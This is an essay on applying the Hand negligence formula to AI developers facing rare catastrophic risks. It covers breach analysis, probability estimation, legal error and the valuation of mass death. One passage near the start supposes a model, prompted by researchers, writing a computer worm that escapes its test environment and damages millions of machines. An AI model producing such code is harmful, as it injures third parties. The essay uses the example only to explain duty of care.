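# Low-Probability Catastrophic Harms and the Hand Formula in AI Negligence Law

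## Negligence and the Hand formula

The Hand formula is a test in American law for deciding whether a person or company was negligent. It compares the cost of a safety precaution with the harm the precaution could be expected to prevent. If the precaution would have cost less than that harm, failing to take it was negligent. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, expressed the test in algebra in 1947, in a dispute over a sunken barge.

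Courts may one day apply the same test to cases about artificial intelligence. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls ordinary negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Products liability may apply too, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. Hand had a leaking barge in mind, but some of the harms that people in the field fear are larger than any a negligence court has dealt with, such as an engineered pandemic or, at the extreme, human extinction. These harms may be very unlikely, but nobody has measured their probability.

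### What a plaintiff has to prove

Tort law is the body of law that lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Negligence is what many lawyers consider its heart, according to OpenCasebook's *Negligence*, a chapter of an online casebook. The plaintiff, who is the person suing, must establish duty, breach, causation and damage. (Some lists run to five elements, usually because they split causation in two.)

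Duty is rarely an obstacle when someone suffers physical injury or loses property. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. In one of their examples, an AI company's researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The machines' owners may have a claim against the company even though they never dealt with it.

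Breach means that the defendant took less than reasonable care. Causation means that the breach led to the injury. Under the usual "but for" test, the plaintiff must show it is more likely than not that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Courts often describe this standard as a likelihood above fifty percent (Robertson, 2009). The plaintiff must also have suffered damage. If a driver carelessly runs a red light but hits nobody, no one can sue for compensation.

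The Hand formula applies only to the breach element of negligence. A defendant can fail it badly and still not be liable if the precaution it skipped would not have prevented the injury.

### The *Anna C*

In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier, carrying flour owned by the United States government. The barge's owner, the Conners Marine Company, had chartered it to the Pennsylvania Railroad along with the services of a bargee, an attendant whose hours were 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. Five more barges were tied alongside it in a row extending into the river.

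On the afternoon of January 4, a tug, the *Carroll*, came to pull a barge out from the next pier, but a line between the two rows blocked its way. A deckhand and a harbormaster from the tug climbed across, adjusted the ropes holding the *Anna C* to its pier, and threw off the line. The tug had backed away about seventy-five feet when the ropes gave way. Wind and tide carried all six barges downriver until the *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. The *Anna C* spilled its flour and sank. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee had gone ashore at five o'clock the day before, and he later made up a story about his absence.

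The tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug were plainly at fault. What remained was whether Conners was at fault too, for the missing bargee, and so had to bear part of its own loss. Hand wrote the opinion in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). He went through about a century of decisions on unattended vessels, found no general rule in them, and said why there could be none. An owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Liability depends on whether

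B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He observed that a storm or a crowded harbor raises the danger, but also that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that, with barges constantly moving in and out during the short days of a wartime January, Conners should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being absent. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

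The damages depended on causation as well as breach. The harbormaster and the deckhand would have ignored a bargee's protests, so a bargee could not have prevented the breakaway, and Conners recovered in full for the collision. Conners bore a third of the damage from the sinking because a bargee could have called for the pumps.

### The formula with numbers in it

P × L is the expected loss. If an accident could have several outcomes, the expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

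Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, considers a railroad whose coal-burning trains run past farmland. In any year there is a 50% chance that sparks start a fire, which would destroy $200,000 worth of crops on average. The railroad could fit spark arresters or electrify the line.

| Precaution | Cost per year (B) | Chance of fire | Expected loss | Expected loss averted |
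|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 50% | $100,000 | $0 |
| Spark arresters | $35,000 | 30% | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Electrification | $200,000 | 0% | $0 | $100,000 |

Spark arresters cost $35,000 and prevent $40,000 in fire damage, so a railroad without them is negligent. Electrification would end the fires altogether, but it costs twice as much as the damage it would prevent, so the railroad is not negligent for going without it. Fields still burn in three years out of ten even when the railroad is careful, and under a pure negligence rule the farmers pay for those fires.

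B includes lost profit as well as the price of the equipment. In a variant of the example, electrification costs only $35,000 a year, but the railroad would also lose 60% of its $350,000 annual net profit on passenger tickets, mostly because steam enthusiasts would stop coming. The burden is therefore $245,000 a year. An AI company that held back a model for more testing would presumably count its lost revenue in the same way.

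### P is the reduction in risk

B should be compared with the expected loss that the precaution averts, shown in the last column of the table. Suppose the arresters cost $60,000 a year. They would avert only $40,000 in expected loss, so the railroad would spend $20,000 a year more than it saved anyone. A careless reading of B < PL would still require them, because $60,000 is less than the total expected loss of $100,000. The P in the formula therefore has to be the fall in probability that the precaution brings, or ΔP (here 50% minus 30%, or 20 percentage points). If a precaution makes the accident less severe rather than less likely, the formula should use the change in L instead.

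Hand's wording is imprecise on this point. He defined P as the chance that the barge would break away, but a bargee on board would have affected only the chance that it sank once holed. Later statements are more precise. In *Mesman v. Crane Pro Services* (2008), the federal appeals court in Chicago referred to the probability of the accident "that the precaution would have prevented". Gilles (2001), in *On Determining Negligence*, likewise compares the cost of a precaution with the reduction in expected accident costs.

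ΔP also depends on the precautions others take. Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, imagine a 10% chance of a $1,000 loss, which the injurer could remove for $60. The expected loss is $100, so the injurer should spend the $60. But if the victim spends $40 on a precaution that halves the risk, the remaining expected loss is $50, less than the $60 precaution, and the injurer who does nothing is no longer negligent.

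Precautions can also be worth more together than separately. In Pandya's version of the railroad example, spark arresters cost $50,000 and avert $40,000 of harm, while a water tank on the locomotive costs $15,000 and averts $12,500. Neither is worth buying alone. Together they cost $65,000 and, because they interact, avert $89,500, so a plaintiff can argue that the railroad should have bought both. This matters for AI because developers combine safeguards, so the value of a missing safeguard depends on the ones already in place.

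### Before the accident, not after

All these quantities are estimated as of the moment before the harm, so the sinking of the *Anna C* does not make P equal to one. Pandya stresses that the calculation uses expected losses rather than the plaintiff's actual losses. Hand found it enough that careless work by others was not "beyond reasonable expectation" in such a busy harbor.

Hand (1949) reasoned the same way two years later in *Moisan v. Loftus*, a case about a truck accident. The driver was doing over fifty miles an hour near midnight on a Vermont road, with his headlights on low beam. Lake Champlain had overflowed the road and frozen. The driver mistook the ice for water, braked hard when he was on it, and hit a tree. Because the injured man was riding as a guest, he had to prove "gross" negligence, which Hand understood as the creation of a higher risk. Hand considered the information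 available to the driver. It was April, hard frosts had become uncommon, and the temperature was only close to freezing. The chance of leaving the road that night was slight, and the passenger lost.

Foreseeability also matters to other elements of negligence. It helps determine to whom a defendant owes a duty, and a claim usually fails if the injury was unforeseeable, even when the defendant was careless. How courts will apply foreseeability to AI is unsettled. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that public warnings by experts, and the companies' own acknowledgments, will make it harder to call serious misuse of a model unforeseeable. They also call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept", and say that judges sometimes find an injury unforeseeable because liability for it seems unfair.

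### Who decides

Usually a jury decides breach. It finds the facts, applies the standard of reasonable care to them and returns a verdict without giving reasons. Gilles points out that the standard instructions typically tell jurors to apply the reasonable person standard without defining it, and that judges rarely disturb the result. So the working meaning of negligence comes largely from jurors who have never heard of B, P and L. (How they actually reason about small risks is a separate matter, with its own experiments.)

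If no reasonable jury could find a breach on the evidence, the judge can decide the point "as a matter of law". In *Moisan*, the trial judge directed a verdict for the driver on this basis, and Hand's court agreed. Judges can disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. In an earlier Vermont case, *Conway v. O'Brien*, Hand's court threw out an award to an injured passenger, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1941. Justice Reed's opinion held that the evidence of gross negligence was enough for a jury. *Carroll Towing* itself had no jury because it was an admiralty case.

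Ramakrishnan suggests that judges might need to screen out many claims against AI developers early, by ruling that there was no duty or no breach, when the threat of liability would keep widely useful capabilities off the market. But he does not want developers' exposure to liability to be minimal, and he leaves open how to strike the balance.

### How seriously courts take the formula

Hand doubted that anyone could quantify the formula's three factors. Hand (1940), in *Conway v. O'Brien*, already described them in words and warned that in practice they resist quantitative estimate. In *Moisan* he was blunter, writing that only the cost of care can ever be quantified, and often not even that. He thought injuries varied too widely to estimate. Probabilities could in theory come from statistics, he wrote, but the statistics "never are" available, and probability varies with the severity of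 the injury anyway. He called all attempts to quantify the factors "illusory", useful at most for directing attention to whichever factor decides the case.

Better data would not be enough either. Gilles gives the example of a surgeon who could have ordered $1,000 worth of tests and so spared a patient a 1% chance of losing the use of her left leg. The tests were worth ordering only if the use of a leg is worth more than $100,000, and someone has to make that judgment even though every fact is known.

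Scholars disagree about how much influence the formula has in the courts. Wright (2003) argues in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* that it has very little. He counts eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned the test, all between 1938 and 1949, and finds none in which it settled the negligence issue. From 1947 to July 2002, state courts cited *Carroll Towing* only forty-nine times. Federal appeals courts cited it fifty-seven times, and twenty-five of those citations came from the Seventh Circuit after Richard Posner, the formula's best-known champion, had joined that court. Wright thinks judges instead decide by standards of justice that consider the rights of the people involved. Gilles, however, reports that judicial opinions in a majority of states recognize Hand-style balancing as authoritative, and that no American jurisdiction clearly rejects it.

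These findings conflict less than they appear to. Wright counts citations and decisive applications, while Gilles counts endorsements, and a court can endorse a test early in its opinion and then decide on other grounds. Posner himself acknowledged the formula's limits in the Seventh Circuit's *McCarty v. Pheasant Run, Inc.* (1987). A hotel guest attacked by an intruder argued that the hotel should have had better locks and more than two guards for over 500 rooms. The jury found for the hotel, and the Seventh Circuit let the verdict stand. Posner conceded that Illinois courts do not cite the formula, though he thought they weigh the same factors. He also conceded that the parties ordinarily give the jury no figures to put into it, so it has "greater analytic than operational significance".

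Rough judgment of this sort is tolerable for hotel doors and icy roads, because jurors have some sense of how often such things go wrong and how bad the results are. Nobody has that sense for an AI catastrophe, so it is unclear what B < PL requires of a developer when P is tiny, L is enormous, and neither has ever been measured.

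## What the formula says about a rare catastrophe

Ramakrishnan gives an example in a footnote with all the figures needed to apply the Hand formula. An AI developer faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in damage and can adopt one of three safety regimes. A basic regime costs $10 million and reduces the risk to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and reduces it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and reduces it to 0.1%. Ramakrishnan uses the example to make a point about developers who could never pay for the harm they might do, and does not apply the formula himself.

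Because P is the reduction in risk, each regime's extra cost over the next cheaper one has to be weighed against the extra expected loss it averts. The basic regime costs $10 million and removes one percentage point of risk, which averts $2 billion in expected loss. The advanced regime costs another $40 million and averts another $1 billion. The last step costs another $150 million and averts another $800 million. Each step averts far more than it costs, so a developer who stopped at the advanced regime would be negligent.

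Now suppose the true probabilities are a hundred times smaller, so the developer starts from a risk of 0.02%. The costs and the size of the loss stay the same.

| Step | Extra cost | Expected loss averted, stated risks | Risks divided by 10 | Risks divided by 100 | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to basic | $10 million | $2 billion | $200 million | $20 million | 0.005% |
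| Basic to advanced | $40 million | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million | 0.02% |
| Advanced to comprehensive | $150 million | $800 million | $80 million | $8 million | 0.075% |

Only the basic regime still passes the Hand test. The advanced regime would now cost $40 million more to avert $10 million in expected harm, so the developer who stopped at the basic regime has taken reasonable care.

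The last column gives the break-even probability, which is the extra cost divided by the loss (B/L). For the comprehensive regime, this is $150 million divided by $200 billion, or 0.075%, about one chance in 1,300. This number is useful because a court only has to decide whether the regime reduces the risk by more or less than 0.075 percentage points, not by exactly how much. On the stated figures, the reduction is 0.4 points, more than five times what the formula requires. If the risks are divided by ten, the reduction is 0.04 points, and the formula no longer requires the step.

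With the risks divided by ten, the comprehensive regime costs $200 million and averts $380 million in expected harm, so a court that weighed it as one package would require it. But $150 million of that cost averts only $80 million of the harm, so a court that weighed the regime step by step would not require that part.

### Costly precautions, fragile verdicts

A large L makes expensive precautions mandatory at very small probabilities. Pandya's spark arresters cost $35,000 a year and had to cut the chance of a $200,000 fire by at least 17.5 percentage points. The last step in Ramakrishnan's example costs over four thousand times as much, and it has to remove less than a tenth of one point. In *Moisan* the slight chance of leaving the road was enough to defeat the passenger. A developer facing a $200 billion loss cannot win just by showing that the catastrophe was very unlikely. (How anyone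 arrives at a figure for L is a separate problem, but a loss ten times larger would make every break-even probability ten times smaller.)

Some of these verdicts depend heavily on the probability estimates. If the stated probabilities are six times too high, the formula no longer requires the comprehensive regime. It still requires the advanced regime if they are up to 25 times too high, and the basic regime if they are up to 200 times too high. So experts who disagree tenfold about the risk can still agree that a developer with no safety regime was negligent. Their disagreement decides the case only when the developer has already taken the cheap precautions and the plaintiff argues it should have taken the expensive one. Lawsuits against large AI companies seem more likely to be of this second kind.

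A fairly small mistake about P would also reverse the verdict on the spark arresters, which cut the risk by 20 points when 17.5 would have been enough. But mistakes about P are likely to be larger for a rare catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, describes its results as broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". By that standard, two estimates can differ tenfold and still count as agreeing, and a tenfold difference is more than enough to change whether the comprehensive regime was required.

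### Why the estimate is likely to be wrong

A railroad that starts a fire every other year will soon notice if it has badly misjudged the risk. Catastrophes are too rare for an error to show up this quickly. The chance of a decade without one is about 90% if the yearly risk is 1%, and about 99.9% if the yearly risk is 0.01%. A safe decade is therefore almost no evidence about which yearly risk is right, although one is a hundred times the other. AI developers also replace their models every few months, so even a long safe record would mostly concern systems no longer in use.

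Without a record of losses, an estimate has to come from an argument about how the catastrophe could happen, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what this does to very small numbers. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the expert's argument is sound. The expert reports P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. What everyone wants is

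P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an expert reports a risk of one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The possible flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure. For a $200 billion loss, the Hand formula would justify spending at most $200 to remove the risk using the expert's figure, and about $200,000 using the corrected one.

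One chance in a thousand of a serious flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. They also examine the safety case for a particle collider on Long Island, which some people feared might produce "strange matter" that could convert the whole planet. An influential analysis put that risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

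And the argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the stars have survived natural collisions of the same kind. But people can only make this observation on a planet that has survived, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers, Tegmark and Bostrom, noticed the problem and fixed it. (Their repaired bound was lower, under one in a trillion per year.)

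Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, follows a decade of safety arguments about another worry, that colliders might create black holes. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. Two years later two teams showed that, on certain assumptions, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could. Its operator, CERN, then argued that any black hole would evaporate at once. After a pioneer of the evaporation theory cast doubt on it, CERN commissioned a new argument, based partly on the survival of certain stars. Johnson does not conclude that the collider is dangerous, but the reasons given for its safety kept changing, and a court would have had to rely on experts with ties to the project. A full assessment also needed physics that the collider was built to discover. AI developers have a similar difficulty, since they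 learn much of what a new model can do only after they have trained it.

In a negligence case, it matters that the correction from Ord and colleagues raises an estimate only when the estimate is already tiny, because then almost any alternative is higher. An expert's estimate of 2% could just as easily be too high as too low.

The correction also raises P, but the Hand formula uses ΔP, the amount by which a precaution reduces P. Suppose a developer's safety argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. That adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, more than the 0.075% break-even for the comprehensive regime. This extra risk counts against the developer only if the comprehensive regime would have removed most of it, and a regime designed around the flawed argument might not. For example, a filter for requests about known pathogens would not reduce a danger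 that nobody had thought of. Broad precautions, such as a slow release that the developer can reverse, are more likely to reduce it.

*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using an AI system's internal risk assessments to supply the probabilities and losses the Hand formula requires, so that plaintiffs could obtain evidence instead of relying on speculation. These records could help prove what a developer knew, but they would not make the estimates accurate, because the system has no more past catastrophes to learn from than the experts do. Ramakrishnan also expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating poorly understood risks, which would leave fewer records to obtain.

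A court still has to decide the case despite these difficulties. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. It argues that when a choice is unavoidable, people have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. That seems right, and the estimates can sometimes be improved. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a risk model correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. For AI, this would work to the extent that large failures have the same causes as small ones.

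### When courts make mistakes

Apart from these mistakes about the risk, courts also make mistakes in judging care, and developers will plan for them. Weil argues in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that such mistakes distort behavior even if courts err equally often in both directions.

Weil's argument depends on how abruptly liability begins under the negligence rule. A defendant found slightly careless may have to pay for the whole accident, while one found just careful enough pays nothing. If courts make small errors, people close to the legal standard take more care than they should, because a little extra improves their chance of paying nothing. If courts make large errors, people take too little care, because a careless defendant has a good chance of avoiding liability. Weil imagines a $900 precaution that would remove a 1% chance of a $100,000 injury.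 It averts $1,000 in expected loss, so the injurer should take it. But a self-interested injurer will do so only if the chance of being held liable after an accident is above 90%, and Weil doubts that courts are that accurate.

The model behind this comes from Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*. Let x be the riskiness of the defendant's conduct, H(x) the expected harm, and F(x) the probability that a court will find the conduct too risky. F′ and H′ are the rates at which these rise with x. At the level of x that is best for society, the defendant will want to be more careful still if

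F′(x) × H(x) > [1 − F(x)] × H′(x).

The left side is what the defendant saves by improving its odds in court, and the right side is the part of any additional harm that it can expect not to pay for.

An enormous loss does not by itself lead to excessive care, because the size of the loss, H, multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Whether care is excessive depends on how much risk remains compared with how much further care would remove. Excessive care is therefore most likely when a developer is left with a large risk that it can do little to reduce. The legal benefit of extra precautions to the developer may then exceed their benefit to safety.

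The effect of uncertainty on care depends on which harm the defendant pays for. Calfee and Craswell find that if damages cover only the additional harm caused by the lack of care, uncertainty leads only to too little care. *Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998) illustrates this with Marcel Kahan's example of a cricket club that should build a ten-foot fence, but courts wrongly insist on eleven. If the club pays only for balls that an eleven-foot fence would have stopped, it will still build the ten-foot fence, because paying for those few balls is cheaper than adding a foot. Schwartz thinks courts may hold defendants liable for all the harm when it is too hard to tell which harm care would have prevented. An AI catastrophe could well be such a case.

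The but-for test can also defeat a claim against a developer who was negligent under the formula. The last step in Ramakrishnan's example cuts the risk from 0.5% to 0.1%, which would prevent four catastrophes in five, so a plaintiff could argue that its absence probably caused the disaster. When the risks are a hundred times smaller, the formula requires only the basic regime, which just halves the risk. A developer who skipped it could reply that the catastrophe was as likely as not to happen anyway, and would win unless the plaintiff had evidence of how the particular catastrophe came about.

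Weil's worry about too little care applies to some rare catastrophes but not others. Choosing a safety regime is more like a yes-or-no choice than a sliding scale, and Schwartz reports that in models of yes-or-no choices, legal errors only weaken deterrence. How much they weaken it depends on the margin by which a precaution passes the formula. On the stated figures, courts could be wrong most of the time and still induce the developer to adopt both regimes. If we repeat Weil's calculation with these figures, the developer would pay for the comprehensive regime as long as it expected at least a 19% chance of being held liable ($150 million divided by $800 million), and for the basic regime at a chance of only 0.5%.

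When the risks are a hundred times smaller, the basic regime costs $10 million and averts $20 million in expected harm, so the chance of liability for skipping it has to be at least 50% for the developer to break even by adopting it. If courts overestimate the risk tenfold half the time and underestimate it tenfold the other half, they would hold the developer liable half the time, and it would have no financial reason to choose either way. Weil's argument therefore has little force when a precaution is plainly worth its cost, but considerable force when the probability of harm is low enough to make the case close.

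All these percentages assume a developer who could pay $200 billion. The developer in Ramakrishnan's example has assets of $5 billion, which changes its incentives considerably. The percentages also assume that the developer can guess how courts will rule. Insurers can learn how courts rule on car accidents from thousands of verdicts, but there are no verdicts about AI catastrophes. Even for ordinary accidents, Schwartz found no evidence on how often courts err, and Weil points out that measuring their errors would require knowing the correct B, P and L.

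Weil sees the problem as a reason for strict liability, at least where the victims had no dealings with the injurer. Under strict liability, injurers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, so there is no verdict about care to predict. The early dismissals that Ramakrishnan suggests would answer only half of Weil's objection. They would make developers less prone to excessive care, but they would also lower the chance that a careless developer has to pay, which would make too little care more likely in close cases.

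## Putting a value on mass death and extinction

Ramakrishnan's example assumes a loss (L) of $200 billion. In a real case, someone would have to calculate L, and if the harm is mostly deaths, that means putting a dollar value on a death.

### What one death costs

Economists start with small risks because people routinely put prices on them. Dangerous jobs pay more than safe ones, and people pay for smoke alarms and airbags. Sunstein, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, gives an example in which avoiding a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is worth $600 to the average person. If ten thousand people each face that risk, one of them will die on average, and avoiding it is worth $6 million to the group. This total is the value of a statistical life. It measures what many people together would pay for a little more safety each, not what any one of them would accept in exchange for dying.

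American agencies mostly derive the value of a statistical life from wages, while European ones tend to use surveys, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. These values are quite uncertain. For 2021, the department's main estimate was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

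Courts award much less when someone dies, because they measure different losses. Keating explains in *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* that under the old common law, a victim's claim ended when the victim died. In 1846 an English statute, Lord Campbell's Act, gave dependent relatives a claim for the money the dead person would probably have provided, and American states copied it with variations. Other statutes let the estate pursue claims the victim already had before dying. In the vast majority of states, neither kind of statute compensates for what the life was worth to the person who lost it, so it can be cheaper to kill someone than to injure them. Between 1984 and 1993, New York City juries awarded an average of over $1 million for a wrongful death and over $3 million in injury cases.

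Companies have sometimes used even lower figures. Geistfeld's *Reconciling Cost-Benefit Analysis with the Principle That Safety Matters More Than Money* describes a 1973 General Motors memo that valued a life at $200,000. At that value, about 500 deaths a year from fires after collisions, spread over 41 million cars on the road, cost the company $2.40 per car. At $14.2 million per life, they would have cost about $173 per car.

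The table applies each measure to one death and to 100,000 deaths, then to a precaution that costs $150 million, as in the last step of Ramakrishnan's example.

| Measure of L | One death | 100,000 deaths | Break-even probability for 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | $14.2 million | $1.42 trillion | 1 in 9,500 |
| New York wrongful-death verdicts | about $1 million | about $100 billion | 1 in 670 |
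| General Motors memo | $200,000 | $20 billion | 1 in 130 |

(Inflation would raise the two older figures severalfold, but they would still be far below $14.2 million.)

The value of a statistical life fits the Hand formula better than wrongful-death damages do, because courts judge breach as of the moment before the harm, when the potential victims' own lives are still at stake. But estimates of that value come largely from workers who accept a risk in return for pay, and the victims of an AI catastrophe would not have agreed to such an exchange. Geistfeld thinks cost-benefit rules give too little protection to people who face some deadly risks without their consent, and he would give their safety extra weight.

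Even if a court uses the higher figure to decide breach, the developer pays the lower one in damages. Suppose a $150 million precaution would remove a 0.1% chance of 100,000 deaths. At $14.2 million per death, the precaution averts $1.42 billion in expected loss, so the formula requires it. At $1 million per death, however, the developer's expected damages are only $100 million, so it would save money by skipping the precaution, even if it were certain to lose in court and able to pay. Punitive damages could close this gap, but Keating points out that they mainly target seriously wrongful conduct, and ordinary carelessness can also cause deaths.

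### Whether L grows in step with the deaths

In the table, 100,000 deaths count as 100,000 times as bad as one. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) makes a similar assumption about a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century. He counts it as 2,500 deaths a year and compares that with the annual cost of precautions.

A good argument for counting this way when the catastrophe is improbable is that each person faces only a small risk of death, the kind of risk that the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million figure describes. Suppose a precaution removes a one-in-a-million chance that all 330 million Americans die. Removing that risk is worth $14.20 per person, or about $4.7 billion in total. Multiplying the whole population by $14.2 million and then by one in a million gives the same result.

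The argument weakens as the risk to each person grows, since hardly anyone could pay $14.2 million to escape certain death. Parson (2007) notes in *The Big One* that in standard economic models the value of a statistical life is constant only for risks below roughly one in a thousand.

Adding up individual prices also omits the further harm done when many people die at once. Someone who buys an airbag assumes that an ambulance will come, that the hospital will be open and that their children will inherit the house. A large enough catastrophe kills the rescuers and the heirs too, and more people die because nobody is left to run the water supply. Deaths spread over a century don't have these effects. The Covid-19 pandemic came nowhere near social collapse, but it gives some idea of the size of such extra losses. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that it would cost the United States $16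 trillion, based on a projection of 625,000 deaths. That is $25.6 million per death, more than twice the Department of Transportation's figure for 2020, because the total covers more than the deaths themselves.

Wrongful-death damages compensate survivors, so they fall as a catastrophe wipes out families more completely. At extinction they would be zero, and no court would be left to award them. They therefore can't be the right measure of L for deciding how careful a developer should be.

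L is also higher when the loss is permanent. A society can recover from losing a tenth of its people but may not recover from losing its institutions and skills. The point at which L should rise sharply depends on what makes the loss so bad. Parson places it at the destruction of advanced civilization rather than at the death of "the remaining hungry bands". Someone who cares mainly about future generations would place it at the death of the last survivor, because recovery is possible until then.

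Intuition is a poor guide to the value of large numbers of lives. In an American survey from the early 1990s, people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If people think about human deaths in the same way, asking them to price a whole catastrophe will produce an L that is far too small. Asking what they would pay to reduce their own risk, and then multiplying by the number of people in danger, at least makes the total grow with the size of the catastrophe.

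### Everyone alive today

The simplest way to value extinction is to multiply the number of people alive by the value of a statistical life. Eight billion people at $14.2 million each come to about $114 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year. For Americans alone, the figure is $4.7 quadrillion. The world total is probably too high, since $14.2 million reflects American incomes and people in poorer countries can pay less for safety. A court might still hesitate to value a death less because the victim was poor.

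In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, Posner valued extinction at only $600 trillion, according to Parson's review. He took 6 billion deaths, doubled them to account for future lives, and multiplied by $50,000. The $50,000 figure is so low because Posner cut the value of a life about a hundredfold for risks below one in a million. He argued that studies of people's choices don't cover such small risks, that people tend to ignore them, and that the value of a life might change for very small risks as it does for very large ones.

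Parson finds none of this persuasive. Studies could hardly observe such choices, because they involve a few dollars or less. People often overestimate tiny risks that are unfamiliar or dreaded. The models that explain why values change for large risks predict a constant value for small ones. Posner's cut also makes human extinction cost a fifth as much as an asteroid strike that most people survive. He valued that smaller strike, with 1.5 billion deaths, at $3 quadrillion because it was likely enough that he didn't apply the cut. The Hand formula already multiplies L by the probability, so lowering L because the probability is low counts the low probability twice.

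Posner then used the formula in reverse, dividing what the government spends on preventing a disaster by the loss to find the probability that would justify the spending. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* reports his figures for a terrorist plague that kills 100 million Americans. At $7 million per life, plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering, the loss is $1 quadrillion. The government was spending $2 billion a year, which would be justified if the annual risk were 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the risk was much higher and the spending therefore too low. The magazine objected that he had left out spending on intelligence work, the military and medical research. It guessed that including these would put the implied risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

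The reversed formula has the same flaw as the careless reading of Hand's: it uses the whole risk instead of the reduction in risk. Parson works out how much this matters. Let E be spending, and suppose the probability of disaster falls as spending rises according to P = k × E⁻ᵃ, where a measures how well the spending works. The total of spending and expected loss is lowest when

E = a × P × L.

Posner's version is right only if a equals 1. If a is 0.2, doubling the budget lowers the risk by 13%, and the right amount to spend is a fifth of the expected loss. If nothing can reduce the risk, the right amount is zero, however large L is.

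The result of his cost-benefit analysis of the Long Island collider can change with either P or L. He put the collider's net benefit at $400 million, leaving aside the risk of destroying the planet. He then assumed a risk of one in ten million a year for ten years and a loss of $600 trillion. This gives an expected cost of about $500 million, which exceeds the benefit, so the collider should not have been built. Parson uses a lower published bound on the risk, 1 in 500 million a year, which reduces the expected cost to $10 million, far below the benefit. But ordinary values of life would make the loss 40 to 100 times larger. Even at the lower risk, the expected cost would then be between $400 million and $1 billion, which equals or exceeds the benefit.

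Shulman and Thornley offer a more careful calculation, which covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and propose government programs costing under $400 billion over a decade. They assume the programs would cut the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by at least five-ninths of those 0.1 points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the bottom of the government's range. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion, well above the programs' cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans alive today. With figures Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefits are over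 twenty times the cost.

They deliberately leave out the far future. Many people don't believe it would be a terrible moral loss if future generations never existed. A government that did believe this would have to impose extreme burdens on living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject that. Counting only the living avoids both problems and still justifies spending much more than governments do now.

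The weak point is the assumption that the programs would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley call this a low bar because the programs would need to prevent a catastrophe in at least one of a thousand possible versions of the world, but they don't show that the programs would do so. On their cautious figures, the package costs more than it is worth if it cuts the risk by less than about 0.06 points. The AI spending is easier to justify. It costs at most $10 billion, so it would pay for itself by lowering the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

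Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks the same question about AI alone. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person ($85,000). Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a risk of death of about 0.3%.

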